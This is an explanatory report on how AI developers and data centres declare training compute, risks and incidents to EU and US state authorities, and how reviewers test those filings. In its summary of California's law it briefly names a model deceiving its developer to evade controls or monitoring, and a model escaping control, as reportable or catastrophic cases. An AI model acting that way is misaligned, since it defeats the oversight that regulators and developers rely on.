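# Self-declarations to AI oversight bodies: how accurate, vague and misleading filings are told apart

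## What must AI developers and data centres declare, and to whom?

Self-declaration is a common tool of regulation in which a company reports facts about itself to a public authority, which uses the report to decide what to accept and what to examine. Tax returns and many emissions reports work this way. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have begun to apply it to AI. Depending on where they operate, companies that train the largest AI models must tell an authority that a model has passed a certain size, what risks they found in it, how they manage those risks, or that something has gone badly wrong.

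A declaration is a statement of fact that a developer or data centre makes about itself to an authority, and a filing is a document that contains one or more declarations. A developer is the organisation that trains a model; EU law uses the word "provider". Most of the declared facts arise inside the company, where the authority cannot see them. Some filings are true. Others contain false figures, leave things out, commit the filer to nothing, or give a wrong impression through true sentences. To tell them apart, a reviewer first has to know what the law required the filer to state.

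### Computing power as a legal trigger

The laws decide who must file largely by a model's training compute, which is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model again and again, and every adjustment takes these operations.

Speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The chips that do this work are accelerators. An Nvidia H100, a common one, has a theoretical peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision usual in training. A facility, meaning a data centre or computing cluster at a known site, has a capacity: the most computing it could do per second with every accelerator at full speed. Training runs fall well short of that peak because chips wait for data and for one another, and the share they do achieve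 is called utilisation. The quantities fit together by multiplication:

training compute = number of accelerators × peak speed of each × utilisation × seconds of training

A hypothetical facility with 20,000 accelerators of 10^15 FLOP/s each has a capacity of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it delivers 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so a training run using the whole facility passes 10^25 FLOP after about 14.5 days and 10^26 FLOP after about 145 days.

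Those two totals are compute thresholds, amounts of computing above which legal duties begin. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the threshold in California, New York and Illinois is 10^26. If the invented run lasts 90 days, it will use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify the EU, but the model is below the threshold in all three states.

California's statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts both integer and floating-point operations. It adds those used in the original training run to those used in later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and reinforcement learning (training in which the model's attempts are scored). New York and Illinois count the same way. A developer that reports only the original run has therefore not reported the total these laws define.

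### Models, practices, incidents and facilities

Declarations under these laws differ in what they describe, and the differences decide what evidence could confirm them.

A declaration about a model covers its training compute, its release date and the results of its risk tests. Logs and test records can in principle show whether it is accurate. A declaration about a developer's practices describes how an organisation behaves over time, for example how it protects its models from theft or who decides on a release. Because it is partly a promise, it can be true when published but untrue six months later, even if the text has not changed. An incident declaration concerns an event on a particular date and depends largely on the developer's judgement of whether the event meets the legal definition. A facility declaration describes the machines at a site and what they could do, regardless of who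 is using them.

The laws treat the last of these very differently from the others, as the rules themselves show.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, since 2 August 2025, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. To identify these models, the European Commission's AI Office looks for training compute above 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Article 53 and Annex XI of the Act require technical documentation for general-purpose models.

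A heavier set of duties begins at 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes this threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models, which the Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". *Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of such a model to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. The two weeks run from when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", so the duty can arise during training or before it starts. Recital 112, an explanatory passage of the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, says providers can know early because training takes considerable planning and they allocate computing in advance. The developer in the invented example, which booked 20,000 accelerators for 90 days, could calculate the training compute before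 starting the run.

The notification must include the information necessary to demonstrate that the model meets the requirement. It is the only filing described here meant solely to establish how much compute was used in training. A provider may attach arguments that its model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission rejects them if they are not sufficiently substantiated. Under Article 52, the Commission may also designate a model as carrying systemic risk if it learns of one that nobody has notified. It may designate other models based on other criteria, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it must keep a public list of models with systemic risk.

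According to SAIG's summary of Article 55, providers of these models must also document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities.

### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws closely resemble one another. California's SB 53 came first, taking effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reported in July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 only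 California's is in force, although New York has already opened registration.

All three define a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents and produce a basic transparency report for each new model. The other requirements apply only to large frontier developers.

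| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Receiving authority | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports go to the Attorney General as well |
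| Statement of identity and ownership | None | Every two years, or on a material change | Every year, or on a material change |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule the agency agrees to |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
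| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as passed by the state Senate. DIGIT stands for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Its portal for large developers opened on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

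The central document in each state is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer explains how it handles catastrophic risk. The statutes define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework covers ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer publishes the framework on its own website, so the authority sees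 the same text as the public, with any redactions. California allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but the developer must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years.

The two states word this duty slightly differently. A Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. This gives a New York reviewer firmer grounds than a Californian one for sending back a vague filing, although how much firmer depends on how DIGIT and the courts interpret the wording.

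Developers publish a transparency report with each new model or substantially modified version. The basic report gives only a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders were involved.

Training compute is not on either list. The 10^26 threshold determines who has to file, but developers calculate their own compute and need not include the figure in their transparency reports. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises companies to write an internal "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions. This would be useful evidence if an authority asked for it, but it is only the law firm's recommendation, and the company keeps the document. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department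 of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

Incident reports are short as well. California's reporting form requires the date, why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists the same four items. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

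California's statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer whose weights are stolen without anyone being hurt therefore doesn't have to report the theft to California, unless it meets one of the other definitions.

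### Facilities and the American reporting plan

None of these state filings describes a facility. The closest is the statement that large developers must file in New York, but it describes the company. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists its contents: the names under which the developer does business, its principal address and its offices in the state, its major owners, and three contact people. An office address is a poor guide to where a company trains its models. The statute does not list computing capacity, but it allows DIGIT to require further information in the form, so New York could perhaps ask for capacity without a new law. Illinois has nearly identical provisions.

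A company that owns a very large data centre and rents it out, but does not train a frontier model of its own, is not a frontier developer under any of the three statutes. It therefore does not have to file anything with their authorities, however many accelerators it runs.

The United States once planned to cover such companies. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required reports on computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a standing version of this duty in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have reported every quarter on models trained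 with more than 10^26 operations, and on clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second over connections of 300 gigabits per second or faster. The reports would have included plans for the following six months. Companies would have had to report even if they only possessed or acquired a large cluster, and they would also have had to answer the Bureau's questions.

A threshold on computing capacity covers different cases from a threshold on training compute. The American proposal's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s equals 100,000 of the hypothetical accelerators, five times as many as the hypothetical facility has. That facility could train a model past the EU's threshold in about two weeks and still be too small to report under the American proposal. A cluster exactly at the American limit, again at 40% utilisation, would need about 29 days to train a model to 10^26 FLOP, but its owner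 would have had to report it even if it was used only for weather forecasting all year.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the proposed rule was based mainly on that order, but also on the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government collect information from industry. The revocation did not affect the Act as a legal basis for the rule. It is unclear whether the Bureau has formally abandoned the proposal.

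The EU notification and the filings required by the three state laws cover models, developers and incidents, not computing capacity. An authority that receives a figure for training compute under these laws therefore has no declared capacity to compare it with. Some European data centres report their energy use under separate rules, but electricity use is at best an indirect sign of AI computing.

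### Five kinds of filing

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the logic of SB 53 as a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims. Verification covers both correctness, meaning that what the filer declared is true, and completeness, meaning that the filer left out nothing it had to declare. A filing can be correct in every line and still omit an entire model. A reviewer can test correctness by starting from a sentence in the filing and looking for evidence, but an omission leaves no sentence to start from. Completeness also depends on what the law requires, which is why the Californian developer with stolen weights could have a complete record despite saying nothing.

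Suppose an authority asks every developer for the training compute of each model above 10^26 FLOP, using California's counting method. One developer has two such models. Model A took 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP in its original run and 0.5 × 10^26 in later reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26. Model B took 2 × 10^26. The developer could file any of the following.

- An accurate filing gives 1.4 × 10^26 for A and 2 × 10^26 for B.
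- A false filing gives 1.1 × 10^26 for A. The model is still above the threshold, but the figure is wrong.
- An incomplete filing gives the right total for A and does not mention B.
- A vague filing states that both models "used substantial computing resources in line with industry norms". No log or invoice that the authority is likely to find could show this to be untrue.
- A misleading filing gives the right total for B and adds that the original training run of A used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP. That is true, and a reasonable reader will conclude that A falls below the threshold.

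These kinds can overlap. The misleading filing is also incomplete, because the authority asked for A's total and did not get it. If the question had covered only "the training run", the same filing would be complete but still misleading. How a filing is classified therefore depends partly on how the question is worded.

State laws in California, New York and Illinois prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and its management, and they bar large developers from making such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. All three exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Omissions fall mainly under the separate duties to publish and report. The prohibitions do not mention vagueness, so a reviewer who receives a vague answer has to rely on whatever level of detail the filing duty requires.

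## What can a facility's own compute filing establish?

Since neither the EU nor the three American states require a filing of this kind, the example here is an invented one. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical 20,000-accelerator facility sends an authority these entries:

- Site: one street address.
- Owner: a named company, with a named director who signs.
- Accelerators: 20,000 of one named type, with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each in 16-bit arithmetic.
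- Network: a single high-speed network joining all 20,000.
- Power: 25 megawatts for computing equipment.
- Operating period: 1 March to 29 May, which is 90 days.

If every entry is true, the address gives the authority a place to visit and a way to link the filing to other records, such as building permits and electricity contracts. The owner's name shows who must answer questions about the site, but not who uses the machines. One company may own the building, a second may own the servers, and a third may rent those servers to train a model.

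The authority can use the accelerator type to look up the peak speed in the manufacturer's specifications instead of relying on the owner's figure. Multiplying that speed by the number of accelerators gives a capacity of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

The network entry helps show whether all of that capacity could serve one model. During training, accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results, and a slow connection leaves them waiting. If the owner had listed four separate networks of 5,000 accelerators each, a single run across all four would be slower and harder to manage, but still possible. The entry is therefore only a guide to what is practical.

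A facility's power supply limits how much computing it can do. The declared 25 megawatts come to 1,250 watts for each of the 20,000 accelerators, including its share of processors, memory and network equipment, which is reasonable for a chip like the H100. With only 10 megawatts, the owner could not run all 20,000 at full speed at once, so the real capacity would be lower than the chip count implies.

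Finally, the operating period turns a speed into an amount, which the authority can compare with the legal thresholds.

### From hardware to training compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate training compute. The parameter-based approach, which the next section covers, starts from the size of the model. The hardware-based approach starts from the machines, so it is the one that can use a facility's filing.

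It rests on the multiplication given earlier. In t seconds, N accelerators with a peak speed of P operations per second can perform at most N × P × t operations, and the utilisation U, a fraction between 0 and 1, scales that maximum down to what a run achieves:

C = N × P × t × U

Here C is the training compute. The filing gives N, P and t, but not U, which depends on the model, the software and how often the run stops. Because t covers the whole calendar period here, U must also account for the hours when machines stood idle or engineers were restarting the run after a fault. An owner who rents out the facility may not know U.

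Setting U to 1 gives the most compute that any training run at the site could have used. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the maximum is 20,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000, or about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Large training runs usually achieve between 20% and 60% of peak, so a realistic figure is between about 3 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula also gives the utilisation a training run would need to cross each threshold. A run would need 6.4% to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP, which almost any serious run would exceed. It would need 64%, slightly above the usual range, to reach the 10^26 FLOP set in California, New York and Illinois. If one developer trained one model on the whole site throughout the 90 days, the model would therefore pass the EU threshold but probably not the 10^26 one.

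That conclusion could easily change. At 60% utilisation, the same run would cross the 10^26 threshold on its 97th day, only a week after the declared period ends. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which could take a model over the threshold months after it left this facility. If the owner had declared a full year of operation, the ceiling would be 6.3 × 10^26, and a single model trained all year above 16% utilisation would exceed the threshold.

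### How the number format changes the answer

A declared peak speed is ambiguous unless the filing also states the number format, which is the number of bits the chip uses to store each value. FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. On accelerators such as the H100, halving the number of bits roughly doubles the peak speed. The thresholds count operations equally in every format, so a developer who trains in FP8 can accumulate FLOP toward them about twice as fast as in FP16 on the same machines.

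| 20,000 accelerators for 90 days | FP16 | FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of each accelerator | 10^15 FLOP/s | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s |
| Ceiling | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| At 20% utilisation | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| At 40% utilisation | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| At 60% utilisation | 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Utilisation needed to pass 10^25 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
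| Utilisation needed to pass 10^26 | 64% | 32% |

With FP8, crossing the Californian threshold takes 32% utilisation, which is well inside the usual range, so the answer changes from "probably not" to "quite possibly". The doubling slightly overstates what the developer gains from FP8. Parts of a training run normally stay in 16 bits, and memory and network connections do not speed up as much as the arithmetic does, so 60% of the FP8 peak is harder to reach than 60% of the FP16 peak. The authority still cannot settle the matter from the filing alone, because the developer chooses the format for each run and the building does not determine it.

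Nvidia also advertises peak speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, which assumes that half of the numbers in certain positions are zero and doubles the figure again. Most training cannot use this. An entry of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for an H100, with no further detail, could therefore refer to FP8 or to FP16 with sparsity, and these imply different ceilings for the same 16-bit training run.

The chip's name and the number of chips are more useful to an authority than a total in FLOP/s, because a reviewer can use the name to work out the peak for each number format. To get a ceiling that holds whatever the developer did, the reviewer should use the fastest format in which the chip can train, which is 4-bit for some newer accelerators.

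### What the filing leaves open

If the entries are true, the authority knows that the site exists, that someone answers for it and that its capacity has an upper limit. It does not know what anyone did with the machines. All of the following are consistent with the same filing, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation:

- One developer trains one model on the whole facility and uses about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.
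- Fifty customers rent 400 accelerators each and train fifty models of about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, all far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
- A company uses every accelerator to answer questions from users of a finished chatbot, and trains nothing.
- A developer uses the facility for half of a training run and a similar one in another country for the other half. The model totals 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and passes the threshold in all three states.

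The entries cannot be used to tell these cases apart, because none of them covers the user, the model, the kind of work or the other sites involved. The fourth case is the most awkward for a regulator because the facility's own share, at 40% utilisation, is only about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. An estimate from this filing alone would put the model below 10^26 FLOP when it is actually above.

A compute provider, a company that supplies computing to AI developers, may know more than its facility's filing contains. At a minimum, it holds billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* that this would probably be enough to tell large-scale training from other work and to measure how much compute it used. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not learn finer details, such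 as what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

An authority could in principle ask a compute provider for a fuller filing, with a line for each large customer. Heim and colleagues note two obstacles. Methods for classifying customers' computing work are not yet robust against attempts to disguise it, and some leading AI companies run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a provider. In those cases the developer itself or a close partner keeps the records, so they are less independent.

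Even an honest provider may struggle to say how much of the work was training. Erben and colleagues point out that developers now use existing models to generate synthetic data for new ones, and that some training methods have a model learn from its own attempts at a task. Both involve running a model much as it runs when serving users. They propose counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the parameters of a deployed model, with specific exclusions. Under such a rule, whether a week of machine time counts could depend on what the developer later did with the output, which the facility's staff might not know.

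### A ceiling for the site, a floor for the company

A true facility filing puts an upper limit on the training done at that site, since 20,000 accelerators can't perform more operations than their peak rate allows. It gives only a minimum for the company's total capacity, because a company with 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s at one address may own or rent ten times more elsewhere.

Suppose a developer files for a single site with 5,000 accelerators of the same kind. In 90 days of 16-bit arithmetic, that site could perform at most 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so no one could have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP there in that time. The developer may still have such a model, however. To rule that out, the authority would need an upper limit on the developer's computing across all sites. Adding up the declared sites gives only a lower limit, unless there is some assurance that the list of sites is complete.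 Checking that the list is complete takes different methods from checking a declared figure.

The ceiling is more useful for checking claims about where and when a model was trained. If the developer says that it trained a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model in 16-bit arithmetic entirely at the 20,000-accelerator facility between March and May, the claim and the filing cannot both be right. The authority does not yet know which is wrong, but it can ask about the discrepancy.

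Both limits depend on the number of accelerators the owner declares. If that number is too low, the ceiling is also too low, and the reviewer may wrongly rule out a large training run. Overstating it makes the floor too high. Understatement is the more serious error for an authority that wants to know who has crossed a threshold.

### The use of a filing nobody has checked

A specific filing changes the authority's position as soon as it arrives, even before anyone verifies it. Still, Heim and colleagues caution that AI companies' reports about themselves may be unreliable, because the companies have growing incentives to obscure their results.

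A facility's compute filing gives the authority a baseline for comparing later filings. If the owner declares 20,000 accelerators in June and 32,000 in September, the authority can ask what the extra 12,000 are for and who is using them. With only the September figure, it would not know that the number had changed.

A director who has to sign for the equipment count also has a reason to find out what it is. Without that requirement, a large company can spread knowledge of its equipment across purchasing, engineering and finance departments, leaving no one with the whole picture. The signature also gives the authority a name to write to if a question comes up later, and the company can hardly reply that nobody was responsible for the count.

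A precise entry is valuable mostly because later evidence can contradict it. Suppose an owner signs a declaration of 20,000 accelerators, and a year later a supplier's invoice shows that 35,000 were delivered to the address before 1 March. On its own, the invoice would prove only a large purchase, which is not an offence. Alongside the declaration, it is evidence that the filing was false or mistaken, or that the owner moved 15,000 machines elsewhere or never switched them on, and the owner has to explain which. The same invoice would not have contradicted an entry such as "substantial computing resources".

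This benefit depends on the authority having something to compare the declaration with, such as an invoice, an employee's account or an inspector's findings. Otherwise, the authority has only the owner's word. The declaration is also more useful if it arrives early. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the EU when they commit resources to a training run, before it begins. If a facility filed at the same point, listing the reserved accelerators and planned dates, an authority could do the arithmetic above and ask questions before the run started.

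### Energy reporting by European data centres

Facility self-declaration has already had one large trial, although it concerns energy and not AI. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires data centres to report every year if their installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. At the invented filing's 1,250 watts per accelerator, about 400 accelerators would meet that threshold, and the hypothetical facility would have 50 times as many. The directive allows operators to withhold trade secrets from publication and exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection.

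The required entries overlap with those in the invented filing. Operators declare the data centre's name and location, its owner and operator, when it opened, its installed power and its floor area. They also report yearly figures for electricity, water, renewable energy and reused heat, and measures of data traffic, storage and server capacity. They do not declare the number or type of accelerators.

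The consultancy EY and two research institutes prepared the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which covers the first round of reporting. Operators had until September 2024 to enter their figures for 2023. By June 2025 the study team had usable data from 770 data centres, about 35% of the 2,199 it estimated were in the EU.

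| | Estimated data centres | Reporting data centres | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU total | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six countries, including Czechia and Romania, contributed no usable data. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* reports participation of around 36% and finds "significant gaps", even though the law requires reporting.

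The true compliance rate could be considerably higher than 35%, because the estimate of 2,199 includes data centres below 500 kilowatts, most of which have no duty to report. That estimate also relies heavily on a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily. The 770 that reported include small sites too, partly because German law sets a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts, and only 608 of them declared more than 500. Nobody can calculate the true rate, because no member state could supply a full count of the data centres on its territory. An authority that started an AI facility register without such a list would also be unable to say how many filings were missing.

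Some of the gaps arose because Germany and the Netherlands missed the deadline for passing on their data, Ireland had trouble building a collection system, and operators ran into technical faults when they uploaded figures. A more lasting cause is colocation, in which the operator provides space, power and cooling and its customers bring their own servers. Colocation sites made up 54% of those reporting. According to the European Commission's assessment, their operators often have no direct access to data about the servers they house, and contracts may forbid them to pass on what they do know. The rules therefore let them estimate server capacity in the first two rounds. These limits are more severe than the ones Heim and colleagues describe, since a cloud company that owns its servers can at least count them. A colocation operator that signed the invented filing might have to ask its tenants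 how many accelerators the site holds.

Operators who reported usually filled in what they could measure themselves. About 94% gave a valid figure for installed power and 97% for total energy use. It is harder to tell whether the figures were right. The study checked entries against one another, for instance to confirm that computing equipment had not used more energy than the whole site, and nearly all passed. It then tested whether certain ratios fell within realistic ranges and, from the results, judged 76.8% of the data centres reliable.

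The most troublesome ratio was full-load hours, the time a site would need at full power to use the energy it declared. It works like the compute formula, with power in place of peak speed and energy in place of operations. Some operators' figures implied more than the 8,760 hours in a year, and others implied fewer than 50. The assessment marked 183 sites as potentially unreliable on this test alone, but gives the overall number as 151. These counts are hard to reconcile, so the 76.8% is best treated as approximate.

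The averages also suggest that some entries are wrong. Mean installed power was about 17,000 kilowatts and mean energy use about 19.8 million kilowatt-hours. Dividing mean energy use by mean power gives only 1,160 hours at full power in a year, whereas the medians, which extreme entries hardly affect, give about 6,200. A few operators entering watts instead of kilowatts could cause a gap like that. The assessment lists misread units, typing mistakes and faulty measurement as likely reasons for strange values.

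Little in this suggests deliberate deception. At a workshop, 75% of 71 participants described the reporting as difficult or fairly difficult, and the EU portal had no automatic checks to warn operators about impossible entries. Some odd figures were also true. For example, a data centre that opened late in the year may have run its cooling and charged its batteries while it held almost no servers, which would make its efficiency ratio look absurd. However, "reliable" in the assessment means only that the numbers were consistent and plausible, and such tests cannot catch a plausible figure that is wrong.

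The measure of server capacity is the weakest part of the scheme for AI. The assessment suggests that this measure may have been too vague and could not capture the performance of servers built around graphics processors such as the H100. An authority could therefore learn from the European database that a site has 25 megawatts of equipment, but not whether that equipment trains models or stores photographs.

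These problems continued in the second round, in 2025. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that confidentiality concerns compromised that round, and that data from the Netherlands, which published more openly than any other member state, showed continuing quality faults. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* also names confidentiality as a leading difficulty for operators.

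The declarations are nonetheless about to matter more. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed a common rating scheme for data centres on 21 September 2026. The European Parliament and the Council would have two months to scrutinise it, according to the Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, which discusses the July 2026 draft, explains that the European database would automatically generate a public label for each site from the reported data, with the first due by 15 August 2027. Unless the Commission has added the automatic checks by then, an operator's mistake over units could appear uncorrected on a public label.

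## How are declared figures tested?

Plausibility checks like those applied to the European energy data miss figures that are wrong but believable. To catch these, a reviewer needs a second figure for the same quantity, derived in a different way. The easiest one to get comes from the developer's own description of its model. Electricity suppliers, cloud companies and chip sellers also keep records relevant to training compute, but these are harder for an authority to obtain. The most intrusive test is to send someone to count the machines.

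### Estimating one training run twice

The hardware formula multiplies machines, speed, time and utilisation. The parameter-based approach ignores the machines and starts from the model. A model's parameters are the learned numbers inside it, and a developer trains a language model on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, in what engineers call a forward pass. This takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works out how to adjust every parameter so that the prediction improves. This backward pass takes about four operations per parameter, which makes six in all:

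C ≈ 6 × A × D

C is the training compute, A is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

The formula counts only active parameters because many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A reviewer who entered the full trillion would get 1.8 × 10^26, which is 20 times too high and above every threshold.

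Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. Using the simple formula, Erben and colleagues calculate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text. Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and did only about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000. A detailed calculation that includes the omitted computation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend the simple formula in most cases, though a developer that trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would need the detailed one.

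A hardware-based estimate for the same model requires more information from the developer. Meta used 16,384 H100s. Large training runs usually last two to four months at 20% to 60% utilisation, which would put the total between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The parameter-based figure is within that range, but a figure twice as large would be too.

Logs narrow the range because they let a developer add up its accelerator-hours (one accelerator running for one hour), so the reviewer no longer has to guess the duration. At 40% utilisation and 10^15 FLOP/s per accelerator, a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 26 million accelerator-hours, or 67 days on 16,384 accelerators. A developer that declared such a run but had logged 60 million accelerator-hours would have to explain how the other 34 million or so were used.

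The authority will probably see only a summary of those logs. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues, and logs for each machine would be unwieldy. They suggest that regulators accept averages for utilisation and participation, along with total running time. This is sensible, but it means the developer prepares both the figure and the evidence for it.

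The assumed utilisation can determine whether a model's estimated compute crosses a threshold. In the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) estimates the compute of an unnamed image generator whose developer reported 200,000 accelerator-hours on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just over the 10^23 mark that helps define a general-purpose model. If the Commission had assumed 40%, the total would have been 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below that mark.

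### Counting the same work differently

Two careful people can also reach different totals because they count different work. As a general rule, the Commission asks providers to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes computing used to generate synthetic data (training material generated by a model), unless the data are publicly accessible. It also includes computing used to generate samples that the developer discarded.

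Generating samples that are later discarded can take more compute than the training itself. Suppose a model generates 100 samples of equal length and the developer trains on the best 10. Generation takes only forward passes, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, but the model generates ten tokens for each one the developer keeps. If the generating model is the same size as the model in training, each kept token takes about 20 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. The Commission expects the developer to declare all 26. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the generation of reusable synthetic data, so a developer that followed their study would declare 6. An honest developer could therefore declare less than a quarter of the figure the Commission expects for this part of the training.

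A hardware estimate can be too high because it may include work that providers need not count. The Commission lets them leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns. They may also leave out recomputation, in which machines repeat forward passes to save memory. If the machines repeat every forward pass, they perform 8 operations per parameter per token, while the formula counts 6. A reviewer who works from accelerator logs has to find out whether the developer already excluded this work from its utilisation figure.

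### How much disagreement is normal

Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods usually agreed and differed by at most a factor of 2, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. A comparison of 23 models with enough public information for both methods found a difference of about 1.4 times, give or take 0.68. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than 10 times as evidence of non-compliance, but they set no rule for a gap of, say, four times. The natural response is to ask for the inputs behind each estimate, which the AI Office has the power to do. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

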